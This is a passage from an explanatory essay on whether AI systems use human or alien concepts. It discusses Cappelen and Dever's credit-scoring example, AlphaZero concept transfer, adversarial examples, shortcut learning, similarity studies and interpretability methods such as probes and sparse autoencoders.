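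Cappelen and Dever find this answer unsatisfying, and compare the program with a human adviser who studies the bank's old loans and then chooses applicants very successfully. When the bank asks what he looks for, he says only that he looks for loans that will be good for the bank. He seems to be holding something back. He must be looking for some property P, and the good of the bank is his reason for looking for it.

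The comparison is less damaging than it seems, because a verdict need not mean the same thing as the evidence for it. A dermatologist may look for moles with uneven borders, but "malignant" does not mean "has uneven borders". Similarly, the adviser's approval can mean that a loan will be good for the bank, even though he has not explained how he can tell. So a program trained towards a human goal could use alien concepts to reach a verdict that expresses a familiar one. SmartCredit may well be such a program.

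Cappelen and Dever also worry that a program might revise the standard by which it scores its own decisions, and this worry is harder to answer. Its designers could give it a further standard for choosing standards, but they might let it revise that one too. In the extreme case, the program searches the data for certain kinds of mathematical structure without pursuing any human goal. If the bank then found that the resulting categories happened to make money, it could use them without knowing what they were.

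### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever propose two ways of dealing with a concept that people cannot translate. One is bridging, which means finding a human content close enough to the alien one to be useful. The two might be similar, or they might overlap, as when a description captures part of what a painting shows. There might also be a regular way of getting from one to the other. "Ouch" is neither true nor false, so it does not mean the same as "I am in pain", but a listener who treats it as a report of pain will usually respond sensibly.

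Integration means learning the alien concept. An easy first step is to define a word for it. Cappelen and Dever's example is "gloobish", defined as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". They call this semantic deference. It lets people talk about the feature, but people learn nothing more about it. Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference, in which "gloobish" means the property itself, much as "elm" means elms even when the speaker cannot recognise one.

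People may not be able to defer to a machine in this way. Deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and a program may not know anything. People might instead learn the concept from examples, but they would have to generalise from those examples as the machine does, and the case of grue shows that the same examples can fit more than one concept.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

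Chess is a good test case because the best programs play far better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports finding many human chess concepts in its network. This is evidence that a machine can arrive at human concepts without human labels, at least in a game with fixed rules.

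Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, that could be compared with the activity of the network's neurons. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and required that

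v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in the worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. So v stands for something that is at least as strongly present in the better plan as in the worse one at every move. Of the lists that met this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most entries to zero and leave out irrelevant features.

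They then discarded concepts that were not teachable or not new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They counted a concept as new if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

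Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, name the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published paper gives their scores without names:

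| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster chose. The advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king exposed, so White can later safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

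The results are encouraging but do not establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts, because they may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to such priming because they already search for unobvious ideas. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions to check for general improvement, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The scores could also understate what the players learned, since only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct and the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments before choosing another.

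It is also unclear how alien the concepts were. Schut and colleagues described the concept in the bishop puzzle as using an opponent's weaknesses to place one's own pieces better, though they warn that this description may be incomplete. They also linked it to familiar concepts such as gaining space, and making such links is a form of bridging. Chess players have words for all of these ideas, but how AlphaZero combined them and when it applied them seemed new.

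Integration would probably be harder in lending. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world and could study AlphaZero's calculations for each puzzle immediately. A loan officer might wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned without words, but people who want to discuss a machine's concept need a name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts. They argue that familiar words encourage people to see human concepts in machines. For example, researchers once found a neuron whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text fairly well, and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that what the neuron tracked might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

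One objection is that people can already describe any concept if they use enough words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. For example, it would be hard to talk about houses without the word "house". Another objection is that machines' concepts will come to match ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen instead once machines can do things that people cannot.

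Researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. To find a word for what Google's model Gemma treats as a good answer, they had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the best and worst answers. They then used the new word in place of "good" in their requests. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give unsafe recipes, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The word therefore captures something about Gemma's scoring, but the difference in scores is small.

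In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple features of a model's answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Using a word moved the answers, on average, 92% of the way from the model's normal behaviour to the training examples. The researchers then asked the model to describe each word, and tested the descriptions by putting them into requests in place of the words. The descriptions moved the answers 83% of the way on average, but only 32% for a word that made the model use "like" more often. Even the best single-word synonyms averaged 39%.

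The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" affected both models in a way that no English speaker would expect, which gives some support to Cappelen and Dever's warning about familiar words. But the concept involved was brevity, so this is not evidence of an alien concept.

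The same is true of most of these experiments, which taught a model concepts that humans already had. Gemma's "good" is closer to what integration requires, but the new word alone gives people only semantic deference. They can use it to get answers that Gemma scores highly, but they still have to work out what those answers have in common.

### What the bank could tell Lucie

Suppose SmartCredit refuses Lucie a loan because she is gloobish, and gloobish people do default more often. The bank has a useful predictor, but European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Cappelen and Dever think this information would be much harder to provide if the system used concepts, such as "gloobish", that humans do not have.

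The bank could try bridging, and tell Lucie that "gloobish" roughly means having an unstable income. That may be true of most gloobish people, but Lucie's income is steady, though low. Approximations tend to fail in unusual cases, and the people in those cases have the most reason to ask for an explanation. Integration is no more promising. If the bank only gives her the word, she learns that she has some feature SmartCredit refuses people for, but not what that feature is. She could study examples, but world-class chess grandmasters who did so still missed about half the puzzles.

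A patient may be better off than Lucie. If a detector flags a mole for reasons nobody can state, a doctor can order a biopsy and explain the result in ordinary terms before anyone operates. Lucie's rejection can't be checked this way, because if she doesn't get the mortgage, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it. She also can't tell whether an error in her data led the system to classify her as gloobish, or what she would have to change before applying again.

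## Can a machine's behaviour show which concept it uses?

SmartCredit's scores might track creditworthiness, the habits of old assessors or an alien property such as gloobishness. Testing the program on applicants whose histories the bank already knows cannot settle which, because any finite set of correct answers fits more than one concept, as with grue.

### Plus, quus and rabbits

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke uses arithmetic to illustrate the problem. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that the person has always used "plus" to mean another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

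| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every answer the person gave in the past fits both addition and the rival function. Testing the person on 68 and 57 rules out this rival, but not another that first differs from addition at a million. What the person would say if asked doesn't settle the matter either. People make mistakes in long sums, so a tendency to give a certain answer doesn't make it correct. Some numbers are also too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

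In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine described a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing can't distinguish them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to suit any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation the right one. This thesis, called the indeterminacy of translation, is stronger than the claim that the linguist can't find out which translation is right.

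Both arguments apply to people as much as to machines, yet teachers don't worry that a child has learned quus. Children have similar brains and tend to find the same continuation of a pattern natural. They also get similar lessons, and adults correct their mistakes. Kripke thought that this background of agreement and correction entitles people to say that someone means addition. A sceptic can still ask what the whole community means, but in practice a child is very unlikely to have learned quus.

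A network has less of this background. Training corrected its errors using SmartCredit's labels, but it does not share a loan officer's biology or upbringing. Even if the network and the officer did equally well on the same thousand files, the bank would have better grounds for predicting how the officer would treat an unusual applicant than how the network would.

### Small changes that flip an answer

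Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a classifier's answer, show that a network can respond differently from people to a case that looks ordinary. In a well-known example from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint for people to notice, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

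The attacker uses much the same calculation as in training, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights. For each pixel value, the calculation gives the direction that lowers the score for the right answer, and the attacker moves every value a tiny step that way. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and prints "panda" if the total is above zero. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a step of 0.004 is about the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. Together the steps lower the total by

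150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6

A photograph that scored 4 now scores −2. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.02, so ordinary graininess rarely has this effect.

Cappelen and Dever argue against the view that a stop sign detector's outputs are evidence but have no content. Training ensures only that the detector responds to some structural property, S, that most of the stop sign photographs have and most of the others lack. Two networks trained on the same photographs can disagree about new ones, so they must be responding to different properties. A stop sign with a few strips of coloured tape on it may no longer have S. Cappelen and Dever infer that S matches stop signs in the training set only by coincidence, so the match gives no reason to expect the detector to be right about new photographs.

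That seems too strong. Stop signs cause the patterns of light in photographs of them, so the match between S and stop signs is hardly a coincidence, and designers can check it on photographs they kept out of training. But such a check covers only photographs similar to the ones tested. Cappelen and Dever are also right that the detector's response to the tape is a "misclassification" only if its output is about stop signs rather than S.

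Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit real features of the world. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that a network gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog. They then trained a new network on these photographs, using the wrong labels. It still classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The visible dogs couldn't have taught it to recognise cats, so the faint alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. On this view, the original network was using real evidence that people cannot see.

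The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that these patterns are predictive but points out that some may be artefacts of how a system processes the world. Lens flare, for example, is an artefact of light passing through a camera, but someone who knows how it arises can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner thinks researchers need a similar understanding of the patterns networks detect before deciding which to rely on. The experiment does not provide that understanding, because it tested prediction on photographs from the same collection. A pattern could be predictive in that test because of what cats look like or because of how someone collected and shrank the pictures.

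### Shortcuts

Networks can also go wrong without an attacker if they learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the target property. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes swapped corners, it classified the stars as moons because it had learned to use position.

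The same thing happens with real photographs. A network that recognises cows in fields may miss a cow on a beach, because it learned to use grass to predict the label "cow". Medical images contain shortcuts too, such as marks that hospital staff leave on them. Standard tests often fail to reveal these problems because their pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

Shortcuts are a more practical worry than quus. Anyone who prefers simple hypotheses will reject quus because it is a contrived function. But position is a simpler property than being a star, and a network may well learn it first. So a preference for simple explanations, which protects people from many odd hypotheses, can lead a network to the wrong concept.

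### Texture or shape?

The most influential attempt to find out what image classifiers respond to is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It used 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People, who saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, and four networks of the time were tested on them. Both groups had recognised nearly all of the original photographs. When people named one of the two combined objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%.

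Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The network's design therefore allowed it to use shape, but texture had been good enough for classifying the original photographs.

Later researchers doubt that the hybrids revealed a preference for texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave the networks more of it to respond to. People answered by clicking on small icons of the objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its usual accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut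 each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of small parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. This suggests that the ResNet-50 with older training relied mostly on the shapes of small parts.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that many of the hybrids are hard for anyone to recognise. In one, an elephant texture hides the shape of a keyboard. They also criticise the score because it is a ratio, so a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

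The test's results have the same ambiguity it was meant to resolve. When a network labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", it may be responding to texture, to small local shapes or to whatever fills most of the picture. Researchers had to design further tests to tell these possibilities apart.

Models that combine images with language come closer to people on the original hybrids. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that such models went by shape between 53% and 74% of the time when they picked an answer from a list. Rewording the request moved one model's share between 49% and 72%, so a single model may not have a fixed preference. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that training with language also makes small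 image classifiers rely more on shape.

### The odd one out

Classification tests record which label a system gives. Psychologists also ask which things a person considers alike, since this may show how the person will extend a concept to new cases. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why the third object matters. A tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

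Researchers then look for a small set of dimensions that would explain the choices. Each object gets a score on each dimension, and the similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is

P(i and j) = e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

where s is similarity. With invented scores for food and drink, let tomato be (2, 0), milk and wine both (1, 2), and table (0, 0). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and neither has any similarity to the table, so people should pair them 79% of the time. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 5, and people should pair those two 91% of the time. In real studies, a computer finds the scores that best predict millions of choices, and people then name the dimensions by looking at the objects that score highest.

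The standard collection has 1,854 everyday objects and 4.7 million human choices. Random guessing would match a third of those choices. People often disagree with one another, so even an ideal predictor would match only about two thirds.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same 4.7 million sets of three objects. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. The researchers extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices and compared them with 66 extracted from people's choices. For ChatGPT-3.5, 31 dimensions had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did. Many of the shared dimensions concerned kinds of things, such as animals, food and vehicles. People also used colours such as red and white, which were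 missing from both models' dimensions. ChatGPT-3.5 divided some categories more finely than people did, separating frozen treats from hot drinks, for instance.

This is considerable agreement for systems with no training on the task, though 0.4 is a modest threshold. The gaps also make sense for a model that had learned about the objects only from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across about 4,442 words, with text-only models matching human ratings less well on features tied to the senses and movement.

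### The same choice on different grounds

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared people with VGG-16, an older image classifier. VGG-16 cannot answer questions, so the researchers calculated its odd-one-out choices from activity near its output. The resulting pattern of similarities correlated with the human one at 0.55. The dimensions underlying people's choices mostly concerned what things are, while the network's more often concerned what they look like. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, and cages and wire mesh scored high.

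Mahner and colleagues removed the dimensions one at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed, to find out which dimension mattered most to it. People and the network made the same choice based on quite different dimensions in a sizeable share of cases. For example, a person might leave out a hammer because the other two objects are animals, while the network might leave it out because they are brown. These choices would count as agreement if only the answers were compared.

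Language models can also sort things into the same categories as people but differ on which members are typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items from 34 categories used in classic psychology experiments. The researchers grouped the items by the similarity of each model's vectors for them. The groups matched human categories at about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. People also consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings of typicality was below 0.2.

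That result is limited evidence about behaviour, because Shani and colleagues measured vectors, mostly at the point where words enter the model, and did not ask the models which birds were typical. A model whose vectors don't reflect typicality could still answer as people do when asked. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of sentences, including sarcasm and slang, agreed fairly well with people's, but that the pattern of similarities among the sentences agreed much less.

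### Training a model towards human judgements

If a network groups things differently from how people do, designers can train it to group them more as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, first adjusted one image model to imitate human odd-one-out choices. They then used that model to produce a much larger set of artificial judgements, and trained other models on these judgements. After this training, one model placed lizards near other animals instead of near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, as it had before.

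The improvement was largest for comparisons between very different kinds of things. The models matched the majority human answer in 36% to 57% of these comparisons before training and in 66% to 69% after it. People agreed with one another 62% of the time, so the models were better than a typical person at predicting the majority.

The training also improved the models' performance on other tasks. They did better in 32 of 40 comparisons when learning categories from one example each, and they made fewer errors on photographs that researchers had selected because networks get them wrong. This is some of the best evidence that similarity judgements matter in practice. A network that groups things as people do seems more likely to apply a category to new cases as people would.

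Recent models still fall short of full agreement. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, on more than 450,000 human odd-one-out choices:

| Condition | Match with human choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL answering immediately | 37–41% |
| Qwen3-VL reasoning first | 52–55% |
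| Qwen3-VL after further training | 56–57% |
| Best possible, given human disagreement | 69% |

E and colleagues wanted the model to share people's reasons as well as their choices. For each set of three objects, they worked out which human dimension had probably mattered most and had a language model write an explanation that used it. They then trained Qwen3-VL on the explanations and choices together. Just telling the smallest model which dimension to use lowered its score from 53% to 49%. The trained model's answers and explanations are more like people's, but an explanation is also behaviour. It could be learned wording that has little to do with how the model chose.

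*Aligned Machine* (2026) compared human judgements of similarity with those of models that search engines use to match texts and images. Agreement was only moderate, and among models of the same type it depended more on the task than on the model. A single score for how human a model's concepts are would hide this variation between tasks.

### What a match can rule out

Similarity judgements mainly reveal conceptions. An oncologist and a patient would probably disagree about which of three tumours was the odd one out, but both refer to cancer. And people on Earth and Twin Earth could agree about every comparison involving "water" while referring to different liquids. So neither a match nor a mismatch between a machine's similarity judgements and ours proves whether it has a human concept.

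Behaviour is more useful for choosing between particular concepts a machine might be using, provided the test includes cases where those concepts give different answers. Suppose the bank suspects that SmartCredit learned the old assessors' prejudice against Lucie's street. The bank could lend to 200 people from that street and 200 from elsewhere, all with scores near 550. If only 16 people from the street default, compared with 60 from elsewhere, SmartCredit has underrated people from the street, and the bank can rule out that the score follows ability to repay equally well everywhere. If about 60 default in each group, the suspicion looks much weaker. Comparing SmartCredit's scores with the assessors' on a thousand more files would not have helped, because a program that had learned their prejudice would match those scores too.

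Even the first result would not settle what the score is about. SmartCredit might be wrong about creditworthiness, as a prejudiced loan officer would be, or right about what the assessors would have thought. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, test results affect the answer because they help show which interpretation of the score gives people the most knowledge. But if the answer depends only on training history, test results are at most evidence of what happened in training.

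The bank can safely ignore some of the remaining rival concepts. Lucie is unaffected if SmartCredit would treat an applicant with a billion bank accounts strangely. But the bank can't safely ignore a rival that gives different answers only in a recession, and it may have no recent cases with which to test for one.

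## Can looking inside a machine show which concept it uses?

The bank may have no data from a recession to test SmartCredit on, but it can examine the program's calculations. If something in the network responds to Lucie's street and lowers her score, the bank might find it without having to lend to hundreds of people. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, look for this kind of evidence. Cappelen and Dever expect less from it, writing that meaning in AI systems is "not easily found by looking under the hood". They think looking inside human skulls would not be much more illuminating.

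### Mechanism and meaning

According to externalism, a concept's content depends partly on history and surroundings, as in the Twin Earth example. If so, examining a machine's insides alone cannot show which concept it uses.

Interpretability researchers can accept this, because they rarely examine the insides alone. To find out what a neuron responds to, they give the network photographs or text and see which ones activate it. They are therefore studying a relation between the network and things outside it, and externalists explain content by relations like this. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, for example, a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Researchers can test the first condition directly, and they can find some evidence about the second by checking whether the rest of the network uses the information.

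Cappelen and Dever want a theory that covers internal states as well as outputs. They are open to attributing reasons to SmartCredit, and someone would have to look inside the network to find out which reasons it had.

Both sides can agree that internal evidence may show what SmartCredit responds to, and which responses affect the score, without settling what the score means. If the bank finds that living on Lucie's street lowers a person's score, it still won't know whether the score is wrong about creditworthiness or right about the old assessors' opinions, because the weights would be the same in either case.

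### Probes

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. To look for missed payments in SmartCredit, the bank could:

1. Choose 2,000 old files, half of them from people who had missed a payment.
2. Run each file through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that the 128 neurons in one layer produce.
3. Train the probe to tell from those 128 numbers whether the person had missed a payment.
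4. Test the probe on new files.

If it does well, that layer contains information about missed payments. But the information may have no effect on the score. SmartCredit's input includes each person's payment history, and a layer may simply pass it along.

Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained language models on tasks where a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, was of no use, and found that probes could still recover it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found that how easily a probe could find a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

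A powerful probe may also learn to calculate the property itself from whatever the layer contains. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) suggested training the same probe on arbitrary labels as a comparison. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the original property reveals little about the network. A probe's failure is not conclusive either, because the information might be in another layer or in a form the probe can't detect.

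### Do stripes matter to "zebra"?

Been Kim and colleagues (2018) developed concept activation vectors to test whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept. In one example, they ask whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras.

Researchers first collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and train a simple probe to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. This gives a direction, v, that points from the random photographs towards the striped ones. For each photograph of a zebra, they then calculate how the classifier's "zebra" score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

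S(x) = ∇F(h) · v

Here h is the list of activations for photograph x, F is the calculation that turns them into a zebra score, and ∇F(h) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. S(x) is a directional derivative. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

An invented layer of three neurons shows the arithmetic. Let v be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and let the zebra score be 2h₁ + h₂ + 3h₃. Then

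S = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (3 × 0) = 2

so each unit of "stripes" adds 2 to the zebra score. In a network this simple, S is the same for every photograph. Real networks have further layers before the output, so S varies. If it were positive for 90 zebra photographs out of 100, the concept's score would be 0.9. A meaningless direction can score highly by luck, so Kim and colleagues repeated the test with many sets of random photographs and discarded concepts that did not differ consistently from chance.

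The derivative describes only the effect of a small nudge. Researchers can also intervene inside the network by removing the stripes direction altogether and watching the output. Suppose one photograph gives the activations (5, 10, 2), and the horse score is 4h₁ − 3h₂ + 10h₃. The photograph's amount of "stripes" is (5 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.8), or 11, and subtracting 11 times v leaves (−1.6, 1.2, 2). For comparison, the researchers also remove an unrelated direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0).

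| Activations | Zebra score | Horse score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 10 | Zebra |
| "Stripes" direction removed | 4 | 10 | Horse |
| Unrelated direction removed | 28 | 20 | Zebra |

The label therefore depends on whatever v stands for, but that may not be stripes. Photographs of striped shirts and awnings may have sharper contrasts than random photographs, in which case v could represent contrast. Testing photographs of chessboards and Dalmatians would help to distinguish these possibilities, since they have strong contrasts but no stripes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the output means "zebra" or "striped animal shaped like a horse". If someone painted stripes on a horse and the classifier answered "zebra", the answer would be wrong under the first meaning but right under the second.

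### Building human concepts in

Designers can avoid some of this investigation by forcing a network to use concepts they have chosen. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part uses only those estimates to produce the result. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) built such models for grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs, and for identifying birds. If the model wrongly detects a bone spur, a doctor can correct that entry and see how the grade changes. A bank with such a model could do the same for Lucie if the entry for missed payments was wrong.

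Extra information can leak through the bottleneck. The first part usually passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and small differences between probabilities can carry information unrelated to the named concept. Suppose a version of SmartCredit estimates whether each applicant has a steady income. Among people who do, it gives 0.90 to those from Lucie's street and 0.91 to everyone else. A reader would take both numbers to mean "yes", but the second part can learn to mark down anyone with 0.90.

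Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found leakage of this kind in an experiment with handwritten digits. A network's estimates for "Is this a 4?" and "Is this a 5?" helped a second model predict whether other digits were odd or even, although a plain "no" to both questions would not have helped. Designers can reduce leakage by passing on only yes or no, though this often makes the system less accurate. Even then, the system's "steady income" concept may not measure steady income, because the first part learned it from labels that may be a poor proxy.

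### Sparse autoencoders

A probe or bottleneck can test only for concepts someone has thought of, so it is unlikely to uncover an alien concept such as gloobishness. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance. Anthropic (2023) adopted them because single neurons did not seem to be natural units for people to understand.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature is a direction d with a strength f, which is zero for most inputs:

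h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

(error in rebuilding h)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where all the strengths are zero or above. The second term penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

A feature that looks like a discovery about the network may partly reflect the researchers' choices. If they allow a longer list of features, for example, an autoencoder may split a single feature for missed payments into separate ones for missed rent and missed card bills. Autoencoders also find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so high scores on common measures of interpretability do not guarantee that the network learned a feature.

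The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how early enthusiasm faded. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature researchers named "God" could also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked at least as well as using features.

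### Changing the board inside a model

Some of the best evidence that a network uses a human concept comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Using probes, they could tell from the model's activations which discs were on which squares. When they altered the activations to change the disc that a probe detected on one square, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Probing alone could not have shown that the model used information about the board, only that its activations contained it.

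At first, researchers could read the board only with fairly complicated probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when used to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model mainly sorted discs this way, rather than into black and white. Someone who had tried only a simple probe for "black" might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of the discs.

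Interventions can mislead too. Removing a direction may leave a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so the output may show only how the network behaves when damaged. Other parts of the network can also compensate for what researchers remove, so a feature may matter a good deal even if removing it barely changes the output.

### Do different networks converge?

If networks with different designs and training data ended up with the same representations, those representations would be more likely to reflect something in the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato, who compared what people see to shadows cast by a deeper reality.

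Huh and colleagues compared an image model with a language model using captioned photographs. For each photograph, they found the other photographs that the image model represented as most similar, then checked how many of their captions were also among those the language model represented as most similar to the original photograph's caption. If the image model's three nearest neighbours for an apple are a pear, a tomato and a red ball, and the language model's are a pear, a tomato and a pie, the overlap is two thirds.

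More capable language models matched image models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

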